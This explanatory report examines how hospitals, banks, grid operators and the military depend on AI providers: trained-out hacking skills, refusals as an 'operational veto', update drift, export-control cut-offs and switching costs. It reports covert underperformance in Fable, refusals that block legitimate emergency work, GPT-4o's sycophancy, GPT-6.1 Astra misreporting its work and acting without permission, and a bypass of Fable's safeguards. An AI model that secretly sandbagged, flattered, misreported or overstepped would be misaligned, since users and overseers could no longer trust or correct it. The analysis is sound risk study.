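A provider that publishes its weights cannot rely on filters, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. It can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous skill, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) explains that the company had noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during later training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it would release and kept the general programming tasks.

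Moonshot measured the effect of cutting the model's hacking skills on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to run code of its choice on the target. A version trained without the cuts succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts lowered the success rate by 9.5 percentage points, far less than the rest of the new training had raised it.

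Defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. A hospital's security team may want to prove that a flaw is exploitable before taking a scanner out of service for repair, and the released model will fail at this somewhat more often. Moonshot argues that open models help people audit old code that rarely gets a security review. Moonshot's test measured attacks, so it doesn't show how much worse the model became at finding and repairing flaws.

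Removing knowledge from a model affects every user, whereas a filter can exempt people the provider has vetted. Users also get no notice of the gap, because the model still attempts the task but does worse. An institution or a criminal group with the weights and enough expertise could train the skill back in. On these figures, removing knowledge is a weak safeguard, though it also does little harm to defenders' work. Removing more would protect the public better but make the model less useful to the hospital.

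### Is the power to refuse a security risk?

The argument that it is runs as follows:

1. An institution builds urgent work around a model.
2. The provider decides which requests the model will refuse, and it decides for all its customers at once.
3. Refusals tend to fall on unusual and dangerous subjects, which are also the subjects of emergencies.
4. The institution cannot overrule a refusal when it happens.
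5. So the provider has partial control over what the institution can do in an emergency.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the case against Anthropic, called a provider's control over refusals an "operational veto". Wei and Shu argue more generally that this control is among the powers a state must keep, because a supplier that determines which options the system presents takes part of the decision away from the officer who formally makes it. Michael also objected, in a CNBC interview quoted in BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*, to a company's "different policy preference that is baked into the model". On that view, the provider's values might affect work the model agrees to do as well as work it refuses.

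One counterargument is that a disclosed limit is an ordinary product term. Manufacturers routinely specify what their products are unfit for, and buyers who need something else go elsewhere. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the proposed limits were based on the company's understanding of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. For example, the company feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Such a limit protects the user as well as the public. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not delayed the military's adoption of its models.

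The reply works best for use restrictions, which a customer can read before signing, and less well for filters and trained refusals. A provider can announce that it blocks toxicology questions, but neither the provider nor the customer can list in advance every question the filter will classify as toxicology.

The disclosed limit is mostly reasonable for a hospital. Blocking help with biological weapons protects everyone, including patients, and a doctor whose question triggers the filter can usually get an answer from the weaker model, a reference book or a poison center. The risk becomes serious if the hospital has dropped those alternatives or if its software shows a blank screen when the filter blocks an answer, both of which the hospital can prevent.

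A police force is a harder case. Detectives who investigate trafficking or bomb threats have to work with criminals' own words, and a filter that checks only the text may be unable to distinguish a detective from a suspect. Blocking a request during an urgent inquiry could do real harm and protect nobody. But a contractual ban on mass surveillance protects residents who have no part in the purchase, and the law may not have caught up with the technology. It would be better for elected legislators to set that limit than for a company, which may change it when its commercial interests change. Until they do, the ban causes the police little difficulty in an emergency, since they knew about it when they chose the product.

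The argument is strongest for an army, which may have no time to consult another source and cannot contact a provider from an isolated network. Even in that case, it supports a weaker conclusion than Michael's. Commanders can plan around a published exclusion of autonomous weapons by buying another system for that purpose, but they cannot plan around a model that unexpectedly declines to explain the rules on detainees. A model can refuse in this way even if its provider has no objection to military work. A contract that permits any lawful use would remove the exclusion from the terms but would not change the model's trained refusals.

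### When the model holds back without saying so

When a model openly refuses a request, the user at least knows to look elsewhere. In covert underperformance, the model gives a deliberately weakened answer and presents it as its best, and the user then acts on that answer.

Anthropic released Fable on June 9 with such a limit, which the model's system card described as safeguards against its use for cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models. Willison (2026) quotes the card's original wording, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it wanted to avoid helping rival developers who were willing to violate its terms. Researchers and developers protested within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability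 limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called it "secret sabotage". The next day Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible. A request that triggers it now goes to an older model or comes back with a stated reason, as with the other filters.

The original safeguard nearly met the definition of a backdoor, since the provider had chosen a harmful response to certain inputs and hidden it from the user. However, Anthropic had published the policy, though in a 319-page document. Customers could know that Fable sometimes held back, but not tell whether it was doing so in a given answer. Lawfare describes the government's fear that "undisclosed guardrails" in Claude could endanger soldiers and civilians. The episode shows that a reputable provider could consider hidden limits acceptable, but not that Anthropic imposed any on the military, since it involved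 a public product and came three months after the designation.

Few hospitals or grid operators build large AI models, so the safeguard would rarely have affected them if it had worked perfectly. But filters make mistakes. When Fable's biology filter blocked harmless questions, users could see it and complain. If a hidden filter had mistaken a utility's forecasting software for frontier AI research, the engineers would have received worse code and probably blamed the model or themselves, so Anthropic would have had no complaint from them to investigate.

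## Remote updates and behavior drift

When engineers notice that the code a model writes has become worse, they often cannot find out whether the provider of an online service changed something. A remote update is a change the provider makes to the model, or to the software around it, without the user installing anything. Behavior drift is a measurable change over time in how a deployed system answers the same kind of request, whatever the cause.

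Remote updates and behavior drift can occur separately. If a provider moves a model to new computers and the institution's test questions get the same answers as before, the provider has made an update without causing drift. Drift could occur without an update under the usage limits that OpenAI set for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT. Subscribers on two of the paid plans could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats switched to a smaller "mini" model until the limit reset. A small clinic on such a plan could get weaker answers at 11 a.m. than at 9 a.m. without any change by OpenAI that morning.

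### What can change behind one product name

A name such as ChatGPT or Claude covers many parts, and the provider can change most of them separately:

- It can replace the weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) counts five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, all under the same name.
- It can rewrite the system prompt or alter a default setting, such as how long the model reasons before answering.
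- It can tighten or loosen the filters.
- It can change the routing, which is the software that decides which model and which server handle each request.
- Rounding the weights to fewer digits (lower numerical precision) makes a model cheaper to run but sometimes changes which word it picks next.
- The hosting software can also change, including the compiler, which translates the model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip.

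In August 2026, OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT but left the July version in Codex, its programming tool, so one name covered two models. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new version as more reliable with facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on the update, adds the month to the name to tell the two apart. The report also gives scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant, before and after two updates. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of the original model's messages kept to OpenAI's policy, compared with 85.2% after the May update and 96.7% after the June one. A hospital that had tested the original would have been using a noticeably different model by July.

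Even a precise version name may not guarantee a particular model. *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15* (FlareCanary, 2026) quotes xAI's notice that the eight retired model names would "continue to resolve". A program that requested one of them would still get an answer, but from a different model and without an error message.

### Why results can worsen when the weights stay fixed

A model whose weights never change can still make more mistakes over time because the institution's work changes. Suppose California's grid adds hundreds of large batteries and engineers start describing battery faults in new abbreviations. Genie, the tool that sorts outage requests for the state's grid operator, would then receive more requests unlike those in its records and would probably make more mistakes, though it would handle last year's requests as well as it did last year. A model trained before regulators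 withdrew a drug may also keep suggesting it, which matters more each month as new patients arrive.

An institution can tell whether worse results come from a change in the system or in the work by periodically rerunning a fixed set of old requests with known correct answers. If the score holds while daily results get worse, the work has probably changed. If the score falls, something in the system has changed, though it may be the institution's own prompts or tools rather than anything the provider did.

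### SolarWinds and CrowdStrike

Conventional software updates have already harmed customers who installed them. Hackers whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds, a Texas company that makes a network-management program called Orion. They hid malicious code in Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then signed and distributed. Customers who checked the digital signature could confirm that an update came from SolarWinds, but not that it was safe. About 18,000 customers installed the compromised updates, and the hackers used them to get further into a much smaller number of networks, including those of several federal agencies. The first of these updates went out in March 2020, and the operation was not exposed until December.

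On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by sending a faulty configuration file to its program on customers' machines. Hospitals postponed procedures and airlines canceled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. Some customers had chosen to keep an older version of the program, but they still received the file because their settings delayed only new versions, not new configuration files.

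An attacker who broke into an AI provider's release system, as hackers did at SolarWinds, could change the model for every online customer at once. Those customers would have even less to inspect than users of SolarWinds' Orion software did, because they never receive a file. The CrowdStrike case suggests that staying on a fixed model version may not be enough if the provider can still change the filters, system prompt or hosting software.

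An advantage of AI services is that the provider can reverse a bad change on its own computers, without anyone visiting customers' machines. But a degraded model is harder to notice than a crashed computer because it keeps answering, and people may act on its answers for weeks before anyone complains.

### Changes that went wrong, 2025–2026

Most of the dates in the table come from the companies' own accounts. For GPT-5.6 Sol they come from users.

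| Product | What changed | Began | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Weights | April 24, 2025 | About April 29 |
| Grok on X | System prompt | May 14, 2025 | Within hours |
| Claude | Routing | August 5, 2025 | September 4; up to two weeks later on other companies' clouds |
| Claude | Server settings | August 25, 2025 | September 2 |
| Claude | Compiler | About August 26, 2025 | September 5; September 12 for one older model |
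| Claude Code | Default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
| Claude Code | Handling of earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 |
| Claude Code | System prompt | April 16, 2026 | April 20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT | Routing | About August 22, 2026 | August 26 for one user; later for some others |

The GPT-4o update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI traced this to several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One change was to base part of the model's training reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

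The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update anyway. It edited the system prompt on the Sunday night to limit the damage, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. A hospital that judged the update by asking its staff whether they liked the answers would probably have made the same mistake.

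The Grok incident required no retraining. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how xAI's chatbot brought up "white genocide" in South Africa for a few hours, even when asked about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. and that its review process "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that the company had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February.

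The Grok incident is the AI case most like SolarWinds, because someone got a change past the supplier's controls and it reached every user of the bot. People noticed the change quickly because the instruction was crude. An instruction that steered purchasing officers toward a particular vendor could have gone unnoticed for much longer. xAI has since published Grok's prompts so outsiders can check them for objectionable instructions, but they have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use.

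In the summer of 2025, infrastructure faults made Claude's answers worse without any change to the model's weights or prompt. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A wrong server setting corrupted some of the text Claude produced. A bug in a compiler for Google's chips interfered with the step that picks out the most probable next words. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, so two customers could send the same request to the same model on the same day and get answers of different quality.

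Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident log, says that detailed user reports helped the company find the bugs. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Customers who bought Claude through another company's cloud waited longer for the routing fix, which reached Google's cloud on September 16 and Amazon's on September 18 (FAUN.dev, 2025). Mike Hearn, commenting on Hacker News, criticized Anthropic for apparently having no unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of code) and for promising mainly to run more evaluations.

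The larger case came the following spring and concerned Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and repairs programs. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three separate causes. First, the company had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the tool sometimes seemed to freeze while Claude was thinking. Second, it tried to save time and money by clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared the reasoning again at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Third, Anthropic added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, which, combined with other prompt changes, made Claude's code worse.

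Anthropic had announced the effort change inside the product, but most users kept the new default even after further notices. The bug passed human and automated code reviews and several layers of tests, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle. Anthropic then took more than a week to find the cause. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm from the instruction about length. Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations only after users complained, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

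Fortune (2026) reports that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks" and that security professionals warned about the quality of its code. Anthropic says the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests directly to the model, was unaffected. A bank that had built its own coding tool on the API would have avoided all three changes, but a bank whose programmers used Claude Code could have been getting worse code for weeks.

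The GPT-5.6 Sol case is less well documented. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one subscriber recorded that GPT-5.5-mini had answered a request for GPT-5.6 without notice. In another thread, *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* (2026), a user complained that the screen still showed 5.6 Sol. OpenAI's team deployed a fix that helped some users. But in the closing reply, someone apparently writing for OpenAI also said that the company may limit access to some models because of "account activity", and declined to explain its checks.

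So some of these switches may have been faults and others policy, and customers could not tell which. OpenAI knew it should warn customers about such switches. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, an older thread, quotes a plan to notify programmers whenever cybersecurity checks rerouted their requests to another model.

### The 2023 drift study

Researchers had tried to measure such changes from outside well before these incidents. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In their best-known test, the model had to say whether a given number was prime, and its accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. The blog post *Yes, the models got dumber* still cites these figures and compares the fall to a bridge losing 95% of its load-bearing capacity.

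The bridge comparison is misleading. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. In their own trials, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost none prime, which suggested that the update had changed the model's default guess rather than removed an ability to identify primes. When Chen and colleagues later added numbers that were not prime, accuracy still fell, but by less, from 84% to 51%.

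The same paper also reports that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. A programmer would simply delete the marks. But if a bank's software passed the model's code straight to another program, that process would have stopped working, even though the model could program as well as before.

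### How many prompts it takes to detect drift

The design company ZURB advises teams to write down what they assume about a model, including its version and refusal rate, as claims they can test. Testing a refusal rate takes more prompts than most people would guess. Suppose a hospital knows that its model refuses 2% of legitimate questions, and wants to find out whether a new version refuses 4%. The number of prompts it needs for each version is approximately

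*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.02 and *p*₂ is 0.04. At the usual 5% significance level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and a test of two identical versions will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. Setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size.

The squared sum is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.058, and the squared difference is 0.0004, which gives about 1,140 prompts per version. The hospital would then expect roughly 23 refusals from the old version and 46 from the new one. With only 100 prompts per version, it would expect two and four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

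Smaller changes need far larger tests. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 2% to 3% takes about 3,800 prompts per version. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. If a fault doubled the refusal rate on 16% of requests, the share affected in Anthropic's worst hour, the overall rate would rise only from 2% to 2.32%. The hospital would need about 32,000 prompts per version to detect that reliably. This helps explain why Anthropic and its customers had such trouble working out what was wrong in 2025.

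The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, so asking 114 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 1,140 different ones. A hospital that ran the test every week would get two or three false alarms a year even if the model never changed, so it should repeat a failed test before acting on it. The hospital also needs to save the old version's answers in advance, because the provider of an online service may withdraw that version on the day the new one arrives.

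### Whether to update or stay

Whether an institution can postpone updates depends largely on its contract, and one that can still has to decide how long to wait. The D.C. Circuit relied on the military's need for new versions of Claude, and hospitals and banks also need new versions because the old ones have known flaws. OpenAI reports that the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. On a test of questions that clinicians ask, the score rose from 38.4 to 54.0.

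The same release did worse in the simulated conversations about self-harm, where the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers when it tried the model on real users, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. On these figures, a hospital that uses ChatGPT to check medical facts has good reason to accept the update quickly, but a crisis line would be wise to run its own tests first.

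Delaying an update and installing it often cause different kinds of problems. A hospital's model might answer 10,000 questions a month and get 100 of them wrong. If an update would prevent 60 of those errors, a month's delay means 60 avoidable wrong answers, some of which nobody will catch. If the same update raises refusals from 2% to 4%, the hospital gets 200 more refusals a month, but the staff can see each one and look elsewhere. The update is then probably worth having, even though it would generate more complaints.

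A newer model can also be worse in ways that are harder to see. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had improved in some respects but was less honest about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the model would also push ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. In a grid operator's agent, these faults could be more dangerous than a drop in general ability. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). After the GPT-4o episode, the company had promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and in this case it did.

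Waiting a few weeks before adopting updates would have spared a customer some of the problems in the table, since the providers corrected the GPT-4o update and all three Claude Code changes within five weeks. But the providers found the faults largely because other people used the new versions and complained, so waiting would not work if every customer did it. It also doesn't protect against changes to routing, server settings or compilers, which customers usually cannot delay.

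Ideally, an institution would let other changes wait but install security fixes at once, because attackers can read about a flaw as easily as customers can. However, providers often deliver both together. The filter that closed a weakness in Fable also flagged more harmless code, so a utility could not accept the protection without the extra interruptions.

Running a model on an isolated network prevents unannounced changes, but it also slows corrections, because someone has to deliver, test and install each one. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, but a flawed copy on an isolated network could stay in use for months after the provider had fixed the online version.

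## Provider exit and shared dependence

Provider exit is the end of supply, whether because the provider chooses to stop, the provider fails or a government orders it. Unlike a change that makes a model worse, it leaves the customer without the model. The exit may turn out to be temporary, but the customer rarely knows that on the first day and has to decide whether to wait or start moving to another model.

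| Cause | Documented case | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Retirement of a model | OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it launched GPT-5 | A few days for paying subscribers; OpenAI removed it again in February 2026 |
| Commercial cut-off | Anthropic ended most direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, in June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the company | About six weeks, until a different company bought Windsurf |
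| Insolvency | No leading model provider has gone bankrupt; Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to build apps for businesses, collapsed in May 2025 | Permanent |
| Sanctions | Microsoft suspended e-mail and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that Russia's Rosneft partly owns, after the EU sanctioned it in July 2025 | About a week |
| Government order | The US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | 19 days for Fable |
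| Safety withdrawal | Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a model for scientists, in November 2022, after critics showed it inventing convincing falsehoods | Permanent |
| Keeping a new model back | Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations only, from April 2026 | No general release; Fable 5, a later model with strong filters, went on sale in June |

Windsurf's chief executive said the company had less than five days' notice. The Nayara case involved e-mail rather than a foundation model, but Nayara, an Indian refiner, comes closest to being a critical institution. An American company cut off its e-mail because of a European law and restored it after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

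When a provider withholds a new model, its customers still have the old one, but a hospital can end up worse protected if attackers get models as capable as the withheld one from somewhere else.

Insolvency is the hardest of these causes to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most leading AI companies carry more debt relative to income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry. But a bankrupt provider's models would be among its most valuable assets, and a buyer would probably want to keep selling access to them. Customers might then face a new owner, higher prices and fewer models rather than a sudden end to the service.

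### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a US government order covering both models, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's requirement that the company get a license before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement took effect immediately and applied "until further notice".

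A "foreign person" is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any organization incorporated elsewhere. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A Detroit hospital therefore could not have let Canadian nurses who commute across the border use Fable unless Anthropic had a license. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

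Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans. Its older models kept working.

The letter did not explain the government's specific concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check these results. The government may have been more worried about what a better bypass could make Fable do, since Fable and Mythos share the same weights and Mythos was exceptionally good at finding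 and exploiting flaws.

The order was issued in the name of national security, but it cut some staff at a national security agency off from a defensive tool. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some analysts at the National Security Agency, which protects American government networks as well as spying on foreign ones, learned that they would lose Mythos 5. An official cited in the report said the agency's testing teams had been using Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for selected cyber defenders, and so had no separate right to it.

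Meanwhile, some of the program's earliest members kept access to the older Mythos Preview. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, names Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, and OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* adds banks. Constantin also reports that the order cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA may not have had access yet, because Techzine describes negotiations over its access that began in late May and went on for months.

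Access came back in stages. On June 26, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5, without a license, to listed "trusted partners" and their foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not restore access to Fable. By then, Anthropic had been negotiating with officials every day, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it on those platforms.

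The legal basis was weak. Letters of this kind are normally narrow. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* gives the example of one requiring a license to sell chipmaking equipment to a particular customer in China. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere.

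It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model is an export. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules when the user received no technology or source code. A Fable user receives answers to questions, but not the model's weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a rival can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt ordinary compiled programs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

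Customers could do little with these arguments while the models were off. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it immediately. Legion, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23 (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026), a week before the controls ended anyway. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

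Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the country producing them can withdraw within days, regardless of alliances. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* objects that the cut-off was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe, because Americans lost the models too. That objection is right about the cut-off but less convincing about the restoration of access, because the first approvals went to American organizations and Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its international partners four days later.

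The damage was probably small, mainly because Fable had been on sale for only three days. Hardly anyone had built essential work around it, and customers could go back to Claude Opus 4.8. The same letter about a model that hospitals had used for a year would have been much more serious, and Anthropic would have had just as little time to warn them.

### Seven months to remove Claude from the Pentagon

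The Pentagon's break with Anthropic shows how long replacing a provider takes when the customer chooses the date. President Trump's order of February 27 gave agencies six months to phase out the company's products, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). Hegseth gave Anthropic the same period to hand over its work to another provider (Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026)). The Pentagon then worked to a 180-day timetable ending around the end of August.

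Replacing Claude looked easy in some respects. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that Claude sat "on top" of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and could not launch a weapon. Removing it would leave that software running. Anthropic had also offered to help with the transition, and its competitors wanted the business.

But at the start of 2026, Claude was still the only large language model publicly known to be running on the department's classified networks. Vetting Claude had taken 18 months, and any replacement also needed approval. The department was also using Claude in military operations in Iran. In mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition there (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

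Contractors also had to remove Anthropic's AI from their own work. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* describes an Air Force memo requiring this, and reports that the Pentagon's target for the whole department had moved to the end of September. On September 11, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department had nearly finished moving its classified work.

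The BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven, the data platform that the software company Palantir runs for it. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC report, puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Counting from the end of August, the delay was closer to five weeks. The BBC report came 220 days after Trump's order.

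Some of that time may reflect caution or the lawsuits rather than technical difficulty. A hospital might switch faster because it has fewer systems and no classified networks. But the Pentagon had a large advantage over Fable's customers in June, because its old model kept working until the new ones were ready.

### What an institution has to replace

Signing up for another model takes minutes. Most of the cost of switching lies in everything the institution has built around the old one. Take a bank that uses a model to sort alerts about possible money laundering. The model summarizes each alert and suggests which ones are harmless, and an analyst decides. To change models, the bank has to go through roughly these steps:

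1. It finds every place where the old model is at work, including inside products from other companies. A bank without an inventory may discover the last one when something stops.
2. It rewrites the prompts. Staff usually refine these by trial and error, and some of the instructions exist only to correct the old model's habits. A different model may take them too literally.
3. It reconnects the tools. The case-management software expects answers in a certain layout, and small differences can stop it from working, as when GPT-4 began putting formatting marks around its code in 2023.
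4. It tests the new model on old alerts with known outcomes. If nobody saved such a set, analysts have to assemble one first, probably with a thousand alerts or more.
5. It gets approvals from its security, privacy and risk staff, and perhaps its regulator. This is often the slowest step, and hiring more engineers doesn't speed it up.
6. Its analysts learn where the new model goes wrong. If the old one tended to overlook joint accounts, they will have got used to checking those, and for a few weeks they may check the wrong things.

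Good design can shorten the work on prompts and tools. Wei and Shu recommend converting every model's output into one common format before other software uses it, and keeping the rules for when to involve a senior person separate from the provider's prompts and filters. They also recommend giving each system a degraded mode for when no approved model is available. This advice is sensible for banks as well as armies, but it does little to shorten testing and approval, which took the Pentagon's suppliers so long.

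### Replacement time against the longest bearable outage

Suppose the bank receives 1,200 alerts each working day. Its analysts can handle all of them with the model but only 480 (40%) by hand. The bank does not allow any alert to wait more than 10 working days.

If analysts take the oldest alerts first, then after *t* days without the model they have dealt with the alerts that arrived in the first 0.4*t* days. The oldest one still waiting is 0.6*t* days old. More generally, if *W* is the longest permitted wait and *m* is the share of the normal workload that staff can do by hand, the longest bearable outage is

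*T* = *W* / (1 − *m*)

With *W* = 10 and *m* = 0.4, that comes to 16.7 working days.

If the prompts and tools together take 10 working days, testing 15, approvals 20 and retraining 5, replacement takes 50 working days. The bank would break its own rule about a third of the way through. It could keep to the rule during an outage as long as Fable's, which lasted 12 working days, because its oldest alert would be just over seven days old, but not after a permanent exit without notice.

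To last 50 days by hand, the bank would need *m* = 0.8, which means twice as many analysts. Testing and approving a second model in advance would normally be cheaper, and would cut the replacement time to the week of retraining plus the time needed to redirect the software.

The calculation also shows why fading skills matter. If experienced analysts leave and their successors work half as fast by hand, *m* falls to 0.2 and the longest outage the bank can bear falls to 12.5 days, so it would barely have got through June. An emergency dispatch center, where *W* is a few minutes, can bear an outage of only minutes unless its staff can do the whole job without the model.

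### Many suppliers, one model

Customers could buy Fable from Anthropic or three large cloud companies, but in June all four stopped supplying it. An institution that had bought access from two of them as a precaution would still have lost the model.

Buying two different products adds little protection if both contain the same model. Suppose that in a given year a provider has a 4% chance of withdrawing its model, a product's maker has a 1% chance of failing, and these events are all independent. A bank with one fraud-detection product has about a 5% chance of losing it. If it adds a second product built on a different provider's model, the chance of losing both in the same year is about 0.25%. If the second product uses the same model, the chance is still about 4%, so the second purchase removes only about a fifth of the risk.

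A bank may not know it is in this position if a product's maker has built on another company's model, as Cursor did with Kimi. Two American models still depend on the same government. On the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back, OpenAI released its new model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for the most advanced AI.

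When a widely used model disappears, its customers all start looking for a replacement in the same week. The remaining providers may not have enough chips for all of them, so a bank that could switch within a week if it were the only one switching might have to wait. Hospitals and power companies would be waiting too, and no regulator is responsible for deciding who goes first.

In a November 2024 report, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of central banks and finance ministries, listed dependence on a few outside suppliers among the main risks of AI. In October 2025 it found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring this dependence. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the times financial firms named one. This figure doesn't measure how much essential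 work ran on each supplier's models or what would happen if a supplier stopped providing them.

### A simulated compromise

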